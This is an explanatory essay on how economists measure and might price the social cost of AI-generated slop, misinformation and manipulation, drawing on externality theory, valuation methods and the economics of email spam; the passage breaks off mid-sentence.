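# The Social Cost of AI-Generated Manipulation, Slop and Misinformation: How It Is Measured and Whether It Can Be Priced

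## What counts as a social cost

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has brought the cost of making an article or a short video close to zero. People use it to write novels and translate letters, but also to fill websites with junk, fake the voices of relatives and mass-produce videos. This material can do considerable harm to people other than its makers, who may waste time, act on false information and sometimes lose trust. The *social cost* of an activity is its total cost to everyone, including people who never chose it. Measuring the social cost of AI-made content, or making producers pay it, first requires deciding what to count.

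### Private and external cost

A private cost is one that the decision-maker bears, like the wages and fuel a factory owner pays for. An external cost lands on somebody else and so never enters the owner's sums. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, uses the example of a power station whose soot harms the health of people living nearby, and adds the two together:

social cost = private cost + external cost

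Economists call the soot an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on third parties and that the price does not reflect. Helbling's *Externalities* (2017) gives research as the standard example of a good externality, because other firms can use the knowledge it produces without paying for it.

Suppose a content farm, a site that publishes cheap articles in volume to collect advertising revenue, pays 10 cents to have a language model write "How to fix a leaking washing machine". (The figures here are invented.) The article contains nothing useful. Forty people click on it, and each loses 15 seconds before going back to the search results. That is ten minutes altogether, or $3 if an hour of their time is worth $18. Advertisers pay the farm 50 cents and get 50 cents' worth of sales from the article.

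The private cost is 10 cents and the external cost is $3, so the social cost is $3.10. The benefit is 50 cents, which leaves society $2.60 worse off. But the farm is 40 cents better off and has an incentive to do it again. As Helbling explains, externalities lead producers who consider only their private costs to produce too much. The *externality ratio* is the external cost divided by the benefit, which here is $3 / $0.50 = 6.

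The forty readers chose to click, but they still count as third parties because the deal that pays for the article is between the farm and its advertisers. They agreed to visit a page that seemed to be about washing machines, and would have stayed away had they known what it was. If one of them did know and clicked out of boredom, that reader's 15 seconds should come out of the sum. In theory, the others could together pay the farm 50 cents to stop. The economist Ronald Coase made such bargains famous in 1960, but they need to be cheap to arrange, and forty strangers who each lost a few cents will never meet to arrange one.

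Benefits need to be measured as carefully as costs. *Consumer surplus* is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. A reader who would have paid up to $5 for an AI-written story gains $4 if it costs $1 and $5 if it is free. A lot of AI-made content is free, so this gain doesn't appear in sales figures, and neither does the wasted time.

### One more article

An estimate of what AI-generated junk costs the world in a year is a total, which a government can use to judge whether the problem deserves attention. Setting the level of a tax instead requires the *marginal external cost*, the cost to third parties of one more unit, because a content farm is deciding whether to publish one more article.

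Suppose the web has 100 useless washing-machine articles that together cost searchers $300 a month, an average of $3 each. Adding one more raises the monthly loss to $305, because every search now takes a bit longer, so the marginal cost is $5. With a tax of $3, a content farm would still publish an article that earns it $4 and costs other people $5. Smith, in a magazine article on externalities, gives the general rule that the best quantity is the one at which marginal social cost equals marginal social benefit. A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to bring about that quantity by charging the producer the marginal external cost.

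The marginal cost can also be zero when the total cost is large. Suppose 100 faked photographs have already led a site's users to disbelieve every picture on it, at a cost of $300. The 101st fake adds nothing to that cost, so a tax on it would restore none of the lost trust.

### The stolen $1,000

A scammer clones the voice of a man's daughter and talks him into sending $1,000. His loss equals the scammer's gain, so the two cancel out when added up across society. The payment is a *transfer*, meaning that money moves from one person to another without being destroyed.

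The crime still has a social cost, which consists of the losses other than the stolen $1,000. The man spends ten hours on the phone to his bank and the police. He is ashamed and sleeps badly. His neighbours hear about it, stop answering unknown numbers and miss calls they would have wanted. The scammer spent days that could have gone into useful work. If we value the man's time at $200, his distress at $500, the neighbours' precautions at $300 and the scammer's labour at $400, the social cost is $1,400.

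Published totals often blur the distinction between social costs and transfers. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, which Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote for the UK Ministry of Defence after sceptics complained that earlier work had exaggerated the problem, separates direct, indirect and defence costs. But it counts victims' losses as direct costs, so the sum of the three still includes money transferred from victims to criminals.

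Distress counts as a social cost even though it has no market price. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, defines social value as everything that affects people's wellbeing, including who gains and who loses. It counts only UK residents, so if a scam call centre abroad takes $1,000 from someone in Leeds, the loss is the full $1,000 because the scammer's gain is excluded. Some people would exclude a thief's gain on moral grounds, wherever the thief lives. Either approach is defensible, but totals based on different approaches are not comparable.

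Transfers are also common in lawful business. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of an expert meeting at Columbia University, describes a maker of history videos who lost roughly 60 per cent of his views in a year and blames AI-made rivals. Most of the advertising money from those views has gone to someone else. The loss to society is any loss to viewers from watching worse history videos, plus the value of the good videos he no longer makes.

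### With AI and without it

The *AI increment* is the harm that would not have happened without generative AI. It can be smaller than the total harm that involves AI. Suppose a region had 1,000 scams a year before voice cloning and has 1,300 now, of which 900 use AI in some way. If scams were already rising and would have reached 1,200 without AI, the AI increment is 100, though a headline would report 900 "AI scams."

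The 1,200 is a *counterfactual*, an estimate of a world nobody can observe, and most of the difficulty comes from estimating it. Renée DiResta, a researcher on online influence campaigns who contributed to the Columbia report, notes that a synthetic image and a real photograph with a false caption can serve the same purpose in a campaign. The number of AI fakes therefore doesn't measure how much deception AI has added. For junk content, the difficulty is knowing what it displaces. Somebody who watched ten minutes of AI-made cats might otherwise have watched ten minutes of human-made cats, read a book, or slept. Weedon and colleagues list this as an open question because answering it requires ranking data that the platforms don't share. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders follow public Facebook posts, in August 2024.

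A useless page about washing machines wastes the same ten minutes of a reader's time whether a model or a freelancer wrote it. AI adds to the social cost by increasing the number of such pages.

### Four harms and some awkward cases

*Slop* is low-quality content that people make in bulk with AI, usually to earn money from attention. This is close to the definition in Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison's *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024) instead defines it as material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", such as an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. The main cost of slop is people's time.

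*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it, and *disinformation* is the deliberate kind. Misinformation causes harm through the decisions people base on it.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, whether or not anything in it is false. Weedon and colleagues note that some researchers separate it from persuasion, which this group regards as healthy, while others study every change of mind as persuasion without judging whether it is good or bad. The distinction is useful for counting costs because someone convinced by a good argument has lost nothing.

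*Epistemic pollution* is damage to the shared sources, trust and habits by which a society finds out what is true. Weedon and colleagues distinguish first-order harms, which an investigator can trace to a particular piece of content, from second-order harms, which accumulate across many pieces. Epistemic pollution is second-order almost by definition. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, prefers "information pollution" for AI slop in general, partly because the phrase also evokes the electricity and water that AI uses. Those are real externalities, but they come from the computing, regardless of the content's quality.

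The definitions overlap, and one scam video can fit all four. They come apart in less obvious cases.

A model writes a romance in four minutes, and a reader buys it for $1 and loves it. The book isn't slop on Willison's test, since she asked for it, though a critic may call it that. She gains some consumer surplus, and her reading harms nobody else. A human novelist may have missed a sale, but that is ordinary competition. Third parties are harmed only when the seller uploads ten thousand such books and everyone looking for something else has to sort through them. Private enjoyment can still harm a third party, however, such as the person a video depicts. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, defend slop with the example of a child who would love a video of their father dancing in his underwear, which AI can supply without the father having to dance. Nishal, Sax and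 Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the example leaves out whether the father wants this.

An accurate advertisement can also impose a social cost. For example, a firm might infer from a woman's searches that her mother has just died, and that evening show her an ad for a bronze memorial plaque. She pays $900 for a plaque that cost $300 to make and that, a month later, she thinks was worth $200. She has lost $700 and the firm has gained $600, so society has lost $100 and the other $600 is a transfer. This is manipulation without misinformation. Strictly, the harm is not an externality, because she was the customer. A rule against such advertising would have to rest on the failure of the textbook assumption that buyers know what they want. If the same technique had changed her vote, the cost would have spread to everyone who lives under the result.

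A man reads in a chatbot's answer that cooked rice keeps for two weeks. Nobody meant to deceive him, so the answer is misinformation rather than disinformation or manipulation. If he eats the rice alone, the harm falls only on the user. If he serves it to guests or posts the advice on a forum, the harm can also reach people who never consulted the chatbot.

Some AI fakes deceive no one. After Turkish authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in March 2025, activists shared AI-made pictures of riot police arresting Pikachu, which gave people living under a repressive government a safer way to mock it. On their own, such pictures do no harm to third parties. DiResta argues that they can still do harm in bulk, by giving cover to other fakes. In January 2026 the White House posted an unlabelled, altered photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest, in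 which she seemed to be crying and her skin had been darkened. Officials dismissed it as a meme, an excuse that DiResta argues a year of cartoonish AI politics had made easier. This is a plausible mechanism for epistemic pollution, but one episode is not enough to estimate how large the effect is.

### The quarrel over "slop"

"Slop" is the most disputed of the four terms because "low quality" is a value judgement. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) point out that readers can mistake human writing for slop and that they don't see plenty of AI writing as slop. When professional editors marked up texts for the study, their judgements were subjective but tracked how useful and accurate the information was and how well the text was written. Automatic tools could not reproduce those judgements reliably, which makes slop hard to count by machine.

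Ordinary users disagree too. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 posts and comments about "AI slop" from six Reddit forums. Most were complaints, about such things as melted faces, cruelty to cartoon animals, and feeds that kept showing slop after users had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times. But the paper also coded 68 instances of enjoyment, some of it guilty. People who post about "AI slop" on Reddit are probably more hostile to it than the average viewer, so the sample likely understates enjoyment. One AI-made soap opera about a betrayed ginger cat had 186.5 million views. Merriam-Webster's summary of 2025, quoted in *'Slop' is Merriam-Webster's 2025 Word of the Year* (Ranara, 2025), was that "People found it annoying, and people ate it up."

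Kommers and colleagues defend AI-generated content on the grounds that people want more content than humans can supply. They argue that most niche tastes are too small to repay the cost of serving them, and that AI removes this cost. They also warn that critics can dismiss popular culture too soon. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, but the songs are now known as the "Great American Songbook" and Rockwell has a museum. The Columbia report of June 2026 repeats the warning, with tabloids, memes, early internet forums and reality TV as examples, but it cites Kommers and colleagues for the point, so it is not independent support.

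Nishal and colleagues persuasively answer that the same reasoning would also defend spam and clickbait. Critics have sometimes been wrong about lowbrow culture, but somebody still has to show that they are wrong about slop. Nishal and colleagues add that kitsch never threatened to make other art harder to produce, whereas slop in large quantities can crowd out human work.

In a count of social costs, the historical argument belongs on the benefit side. If viewers come to value the ginger cat, their consumer surplus rises, but the people who were trying to fix a washing machine have still lost ten minutes. Willison's test, whether anyone asked for the content, is therefore more useful here than any test of quality, though it is hard to apply. Feeds guess what people want from what they click, and Nishal and colleagues argue that platforms create much of the demand they then satisfy, so a view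 is poor evidence that the viewer wanted the content. They do not offer a way to tell manufactured demand from authentic demand, which an economist would have to do to price a viewer's ten minutes.

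## Methods for valuing a harm that has no market price

The ten minutes a reader wastes on a useless article have no market price. Economists infer a value for such harms from things they can observe, such as wages, purchases, medical bills and survey answers. The methods measure different parts of a harm and can give very different figures for the same thing. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes an American survey in which one group of users typically valued a month of Facebook at $5 and another group, asked a different question, valued it at $99.

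### Lost time

The simplest method is the multiplication that priced the washing-machine article:

cost = hours lost × value of an hour

Economists usually start by valuing an hour at the wage, because an employer would not pay for an hour that produced less. They often use a lower figure for free time. Transport planners, for instance, commonly value an hour of personal travel time at about half the wage. At that rate, the article cost its forty readers $1.50 instead of $3. Estimates of the cost of spam email rely heavily on this kind of calculation.

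Multiplying the minutes lost by a value per minute treats all minutes as alike. Forty people who lose 15 seconds each count the same as one person who loses ten minutes, though few of the forty could have done much with 15 seconds. The method also ignores the quality of the time. A viewer who spends ten minutes watching a video of a ginger cat loses nothing if she enjoys it as much as whatever she would have done instead, while ten minutes dealing with a fake tax demand may spoil her whole evening.

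### Precautions

People who fear a harm often spend money to avoid it, and that spending is easier to measure than their feelings. This method values the harm as what they spend with the threat minus what they would spend without it.

Chicago Booth's *Why Fake News Is Bad for Business* describes a study of the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The city began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River in 2014, and lead levels rose. The crisis became national news in January 2016, when the mayor and President Obama declared a state of emergency. Binod Khanal, then a PhD student at the University of Connecticut, tested whether Facebook friendships with people around Flint made Americans elsewhere buy more bottled water. He combined an index of Facebook ties between counties with shop scanner data, and compared the 24 months before the emergency with the 12 months after it. People in a county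 with 10 per cent stronger ties to the Flint area together spent about $20,000 more a month on bottled water, which would be 20 cents each in a county of 100,000 people.

Despite the article's title, this is not an estimate of the cost of fake news, because the lead in Flint was real. Only water bought by people whose own taps were safe was wasted. Sales rose more in connected counties that had themselves broken a health-related water rule, where the bottles may have been a sensible purchase. Friends also talk on the phone, so an index of Facebook ties captures more than the effect of what people read on Facebook. Part of the spending is the shop's profit, which is a transfer rather than a social cost.

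Spending on precautions can understate a harm, since a family that worries but can't afford bottled water adds nothing to the total. High-income counties drove much of the increase that Khanal found. Spending can also overstate a harm when people buy protection that doesn't work. In *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), participants judged news articles with help from either an AI detector or other people. They would pay more for the detector, although it helped them no more than other people did, and on articles by the newer of two models the humans did better than the AI. Their willingness to pay did not rise when the task got harder. Sales of AI detectors are therefore a doubtful guide to how much harm AI fakes do.

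Companies can make a similar calculation about what a false rumour costs them. Shah, Cordes and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Return on Impact of Misinformation Intervention*, propose valuing a customer's belief like this:

value of a belief = (chance that the customer acts on it × value of the action to the company) − advertising cost

If a rumour that a kettle catches fire cuts a customer's chance of buying it from 10 to 4 per cent, and a sale is worth $50 to the maker, the maker loses $3 on average for each customer who believes the rumour. But if those customers buy a rival's kettle instead, most of that $3 is a transfer to the rival. Shah and colleagues also concede that a company cannot observe beliefs and has to guess them from behaviour.

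### Illness and death

The *cost of illness* is the cost of treatment plus the earnings that patients lose. If a chatbot's advice about cooked rice makes 1,000 people ill, each loses a day's work worth $150, and 100 of them see a doctor for $200 each, the cost is $170,000. This total excludes the suffering from the illness itself and the lost days of retired people, who have no earnings to lose.

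For deaths, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk:

value of a statistical life = payment for a lower risk ÷ size of the reduction

If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, a false health claim that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death costs about $13.70 for every person who acts on it. The total cost also depends on how many people acted as they did because of the claim, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

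Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with causes such as secondhand smoke, and they have a standard way of handling it. In studies of the *burden of disease*, they estimate what share of an illness a cause is responsible for:

share due to the cause = P(R − 1) ÷ [1 + P(R − 1)]

Here P is the proportion of people exposed and R is how many times as likely the disease is among them. If 20 per cent of people breathe secondhand smoke and it makes a disease 1.5 times as likely, the smoke accounts for about 9 per cent of cases. Researchers then convert the cases into years of life lost and years lived in poor health.

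Ong and Donovan (2025), in *True Costs of Misinformation*, use secondhand smoke as their model for false information. They say researchers won changes in smoking policy by putting numbers on lost working hours, sick days and ventilation systems. Their project began in March 2022 with a workshop of more than 150 people, including economists and climate modellers, to develop ways of assessing the impact of misinformation. The collection of articles that followed in 2025 is entirely qualitative. In it, Sharma discusses the money behind disinformation in India and explains why the sums are hard to establish.

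Ong and Donovan's opening case illustrates what a full account would include. In September 2024 JD Vance, then a candidate for vice-president, spread the false story that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Within a week, city workers, schools and other public bodies had received at least 33 bomb threats. Schools, a college and government buildings closed, and a festival was cancelled. An accountant could price the closures and the sniffer dogs, but there is no market price for the fear among Haitian residents, who reported vandalism and harassment.

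The smoking formula also needs a value for R, which is hard to estimate for a rumour. People who see a lot of vaccine rumours may already have distrusted vaccines, so a simple comparison would overstate the rumours' effect.

### Asking people

In *contingent valuation*, researchers describe a change and ask people what they would pay for it. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between options at different prices, and researchers work out the values from those choices. Both methods can value harms that don't show up in spending, such as annoyance or fear.

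Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used the second approach to value AI chatbots. In March 2026 they offered each of 1,908 American users one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month. The offer was hypothetical. They then fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted:

P(accept p dollars) = Λ(α + β ln p)

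Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the data determine α and β. The median user, for whom accepting and refusing are equally likely, needs exp(−α/β) dollars, which came to about $11. The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − P(accept p dollars)] dp

The researchers multiplied a value of $124.50 per user per month by 115 million users and twelve months to get a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

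The mean is eleven times the median because some people want a great deal of money. Twelve per cent turned down even $500, and the calculation treats them as if they would have accepted it. The mean is the right figure for a total, because people with high values count as much as anyone else. But if every user had needed only the median amount, the total would have been about $16 billion, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority's answers to a question about a hypothetical payment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out externalities, so the $172 billion estimates what chatbots are worth to their users and excludes effects on others, such as the forty people looking for washing-machine advice.

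In *Fake News*, Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024) asked 2,413 Americans to divide an imaginary $1,000 between consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", a product invented for the study that would cover the risk of harm from inaccurate news. The participants also judged 20 headlines, half of them false, and a random half of the participants learned their score after the first ten. Those who learned that they had done badly lowered their opinion of their own skill and, as a result, were willing to pay more for the insurance.

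Any survey that asks people what protection is worth to them relies on their knowing how much they need it. Assenza and colleagues cite a survey in which 84 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat confident that they could spot fake news, but the participants in their own study were on average poor at it. So stated willingness to pay probably understates the harm of misinformation, especially for the people it fools most easily.

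Complaints can also exaggerate a harm. In an experiment with 654 people, reported in Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, participants rated a short story significantly lower when it was labeled as written by AI. But they spent as long reading it, and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it, as participants who thought a human had written it. This suggests that readers would pay little or nothing to remove the AI label from a story they have already started. The experiment didn't test what they would pay for a search page or feed with less AI content.

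### Paying people to stop

Survey answers about hypothetical money have no financial consequences, so some experimenters pay real money instead. Many use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Participants state the lowest sum they would accept for a deal, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as their figure, they receive the offered amount and must keep their side of the deal. Exaggerating doesn't help them, because someone who would be happy with $40 but asks for $80 gets nothing when the computer offers $60.

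Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Sunstein reports that they recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements and that the median user wanted $100 to leave. Of the 61 per cent who wanted less than $102, they paid a random half to leave. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but were less polarised. They were also happier, less anxious and less depressed, and the improvement was 25 to 40 per cent of what therapy typically brings. A later study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found smaller gains before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and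 leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, compared with leaving for only one week.

After a month off Facebook, the median person in the 2018 experiment still wanted about $86 to stay off for another. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus, since people asked for less after the month away. Sunstein finds it stranger that people still wanted $86 when leaving Facebook had made them feel better. They may have stuck close to their first answer, or not connected their better mood with leaving Facebook. They may also have cared about things other than mood, such as news and contact with friends. The $86 is a sound valuation if this last explanation is right, but mostly reflects a mistake if either of the others is. The experiment cannot show which is right.

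### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The two figures for Facebook at the start of this section come from different questions. *Willingness to pay* is the most someone would pay to have something, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to do without it. In Sunstein's survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site and wanted $99 a month to stop. In standard theory, the two amounts should be close for a cheap product. In experiments with coffee mugs and lottery tickets, people typically ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. For Facebook, they asked about 20 times as much.

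Part of the gap is the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Sunstein suggests further reasons. Some of the low offers may be protests against paying for something that has always been free. Asking people what they would pay also reminds them of what else they could buy with $5, while asking what they would accept does not. And some users may regard the site as a "Wasting Time Good", which they choose to use but think worthless on reflection. He calls these explanations speculative, and distrusts both figures as measures of wellbeing.

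Which of the two questions to ask about slop or misinformation depends on who is entitled to what. If readers are entitled to clean search results, the cost of junk is what they would accept to put up with it. If content farms are entitled to publish what they like, the cost is what readers would pay to be rid of it. If 100 million people each gave the median Facebook answers about a feed free of slop, the annual cost would be $119 billion based on what they would accept and $6 billion based on what they would pay. Researchers who report a survey-based total should state which question they asked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked what users would accept, on the grounds that users already had the chatbots, and that question usually gives the higher number.

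### The collective trap

Both questions assume that everybody else carries on as before. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, dropped that assumption. In the summer of 2023 they put three choices to American college students who used TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake:

1. How much would you need to leave the platform for four weeks while other students stay? The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
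2. How much would you need if we had also asked all the other participating students at your university to leave, for money? The averages fell to $39 and $37.
3. Would you have us take all the participating students off the platform, including you? Here the users would on average *pay*, $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

About 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay for the shutdown in the third question. The researchers call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others do but would rather it did not exist. The most common reason such users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

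The algebra shows where the usual measure goes wrong. Write u(1, X) for what a person gets from using the platform when a share X of others use it, and u(0, X) for what she gets from staying off it. Set u(0, 0), her position if nobody uses it, at zero. For a free product,

usual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

surplus from the product's existence = u(1, X)

The usual method uses being left out of a platform as its baseline, although the platform causes that exclusion. The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to leave for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone leave, including themselves. Together, these figures imply that being off TikTok while everyone else is on it costs the average user about $79 over four weeks, compared with nobody using it. This is a rough figure because the researchers could only offer to remove participating students at one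 campus from TikTok, not abolish it.

The students were not typical of the public or even of TikTok users. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users who started the survey agreed to take part, and people who love the app probably stayed away. The final sample had 371 TikTok users, about three-quarters of them women. But even among the Instagram users who refused to take part, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. On average, participants put the chance that the mass Instagram shutdown would go ahead at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it likelier gave more negative valuations. The researchers also ran the experiment on map apps, where being the only person without one matters less. People still wanted the maps to exist, so the results for TikTok can't come only from a dislike of big technology companies or from the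 wording of the questions. In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that the $24 rises to $43 when they include students who don't use TikTok.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask the third question about chatbots. A job applicant may polish her letter with AI mainly because the other applicants do, and a student may want a chatbot because her classmates have one. If such motives are common, the $172 billion overstates what Americans as a group gain from chatbots. The correction could be small, as it was for maps, whose value stayed positive, or large, as it was for TikTok.

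### Models of demand

The last method avoids asking anybody anything. An economist observes how people respond to prices and quality, and fits a model of what they want, for example:

value to the user = a − (b × price) − (c × amount of junk)

Dividing the effect of junk (c) by the effect of price (b) gives the price cut that would make up for one more unit of junk. Suppose a streaming service loses 2 per cent of its subscribers when it raises its monthly fee by $1, and 6 per cent when slop fills a tenth of its recommendations. Then that much slop is as bad for subscribers as a $3 rise. Estimates of what fake reviews cost shoppers use models of this kind.

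Market studies can capture effects that counting wasted minutes would miss, such as authors giving up or better AI tools bringing in new authors. The market study in the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026) concluded that low-quality AI content hurts consumers and professional creators, but that AI content of high enough quality could benefit both.

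These models require a price that varies, but most of the web is free. They also infer harm from how many people leave a service. If every feed fills with slop at the same rate, people have no better feed to switch to, so the estimated loss is zero.

### One extra ton

Climate economists have the best-known example of a price for a harm that no market prices. The *social cost of carbon* is the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, and they calculate it in four steps:

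1. Project the economy, emissions and climate for the next few centuries.
2. Run the projection again with one extra ton in a given year, and record how much warmer each later year becomes.
3. Convert the extra warming into dollars of damage, such as lost crops, deaths from heat and flooded property.
4. Discount each year's damage to its value today, and add up the results.

As a formula, with D for damage, t for the number of years ahead and r for the discount rate:

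social cost of carbon = Σ (Dₜ with the extra ton − Dₜ without it) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

The discount rate strongly affects estimates of the cost of carbon dioxide emissions because most of the damage lies far in the future. At 2 per cent, $100 of damage in fifty years counts as $37 today, and at 3 per cent as $23. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190 using a rate of 2 per cent, $340 using 1.5 per cent and $120 using 2.5 per cent.

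The result is a marginal external cost. A similar figure for information would need a unit equivalent to the ton. For wasted time, that unit might be 1,000 views of a useless page. If each view wastes 15 seconds, 1,000 views waste a little over four hours, worth $75 at $18 an hour. The damage is immediate, so the discount rate hardly matters, and the main uncertainty is what the visitors would otherwise have found.

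It is hard to find a workable unit for deception and lost trust. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere, but a false message about polling hours can do serious harm in one town on one day and none anywhere else. Every ton also acts through temperature, which can be measured with a thermometer. The nearest equivalent for trust is a survey asking people whom they trust, and the answers change for many reasons. Shah and colleagues face a similar obstacle when they try to extend their formula beyond business, because beliefs with no commercial side have no common reference value.

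CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, came to much the same conclusion about Russian influence operations in the UK. Its researchers found no adequate framework for estimating the effects, and argued that the operations are too varied to measure along one dimension. They think counts of reach and engagement, which come from marketing, are likely to mislead, partly because bots inflate them. They suggest comparing operations on five things: how fast the material reproduces, how many people it reaches, how strongly it resonates, how much of a backlash it provokes and what effects it has in the real world. A government could use such scores to decide which campaign to answer first, but could not derive a tax rate from them.

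## Time lost to unwanted content

Economists put a price on one kind of unwanted content, email spam, long before generative AI. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. These figures are too old to describe email today, but the method suits any message that costs the sender almost nothing and takes up the recipient's time, which now includes much AI-written text.

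### Rebuilding the spam estimate

Most of the $20 billion is the value of lost time. The British website Stop Junk Mail (2012), which thought little of the result, worked through the sum:

1. Spammers sent 90 billion messages a day. Filters let 1.2 per cent through, so about 1.08 billion reached inboxes.
2. Deleting a message takes about 5 seconds, which adds up to 547.5 million hours a year.
3. At $25 an hour, those hours are worth $13.7 billion.

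Anti-spam software, extra servers and the staff to run them cost another $6.5 billion, bringing the total to $20.2 billion. Dividing that by $200 million gives an externality ratio of about 100. A spammer can break even if one message in a million gets a response, and at these figures a million messages cost recipients about $420 worth of time.

Rao and Reiley compared spam with driving and car theft, which also harm third parties. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) reports their figures that driving costs other people about 5 cents a mile and brings in about 60 cents, a ratio of less than 0.1. Car theft costs society about $10 billion a year and earns thieves about $1 billion, a ratio of 10. By this measure, a spammer does ten times as much damage per dollar earned as a car thief. The comparison is loose, though. A working-paper version by Reiley and Rao put spam at only three times the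 ratio for car theft.

### How much of it survives

The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, asked around and concluded that people need about 1 second to deal with a spam message. That cuts the cost to users to $2.8 billion by his rounding. (His post also gives the number of messages that get past filters as 900,000 a day. This looks like a slip, because 900,000 messages would cost users only about $11 million a year.)

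Stop Junk Mail objected to putting any price on the seconds spent deleting junk. Even if every one of those messages went to an American, each of the country's 243.5 million internet users would delete 4.4 a day. That would take 22 seconds, worth 15 cents, which nobody would have earned by working instead. The objection is a good one against a claim about lost output, but social cost also includes lost leisure and annoyance, and people dislike clearing out junk in the evening as well as at work. The objection is a reason to use a lower price, such as half the wage.

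| Assumption | Users' time ($bn) | Total with filtering ($bn) | Externality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds at $25 an hour | 13.7 | 20.2 | 101 |
| 5 seconds at $12.50 an hour | 6.8 | 13.3 | 67 |
| 1 second at $25 an hour | 2.7 | 9.2 | 46 |
| Users' time worth nothing | 0 | 6.5 | 33 |

The ratio stays above 30 even if users' time is valued at zero, because spammers earn so little. The estimate of their revenue therefore deserves as much suspicion as the estimate of seconds lost. Hern and Gans both gave that revenue as about $300 million, which would lower the original ratio to 67. Revenue is also a crude measure of benefit, since it ignores spammers' own costs and any consumer surplus of people who wanted the cheap pills. Security firms' profit is a transfer rather than a social cost, and Gans points out that the $6.5 billion, roughly the annual revenue of the security company Symantec,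 takes no account of what those firms gain.

It is also unclear who bears this cost. The 90 billion messages went to people worldwide, but the calculation values the time lost to each one that got through at an American wage. Hern quotes Rao and Reiley as calling the $20 billion a worldwide cost, while their published abstract assigns it to American firms and consumers. If Americans received one message in ten, their lost time would be worth about $1.4 billion.

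### What filters hide

The 5 seconds apply only to the 1.2 per cent of spam that gets through filters. Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters people would receive 100 times as much spam and lose more than $1 trillion a year. They warned against taking this figure literally, since most people would stop using email first. Gans sensibly concludes that the $8 billion to $20 billion is the price of keeping a system that lets strangers write to you.

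The number of minutes wasted can fall while the harm grows if people spend more on defence. Filters also send some legitimate messages to the junk folder, a loss that Rao mentioned in an interview in *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012) and that the 5-second figure excludes. Email stamps would make senders pay for some of this harm, as would attention bonds, which are small deposits that the recipient can keep.

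Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, keeps a list of evidence on floods of AI-generated content, and cites a finding that AI wrote 51 per cent of spam emails by April 2025. That figure doesn't show how much spam AI has added, since it may be writing messages that spammers would otherwise have written by hand. The bigger change is in messages that a spam filter can't discard, such as a job application or a colleague's report.

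### Effort as a filter

Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of message that used to take some effort to produce, including cover letters, grant proposals and comments on proposed regulations. That effort limited how many were sent. Readers could also take it as a sign that the sender cared, since people seldom spend a day on an application they don't care about.

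A sender will apply for something when

chance of success × value of success > cost of applying

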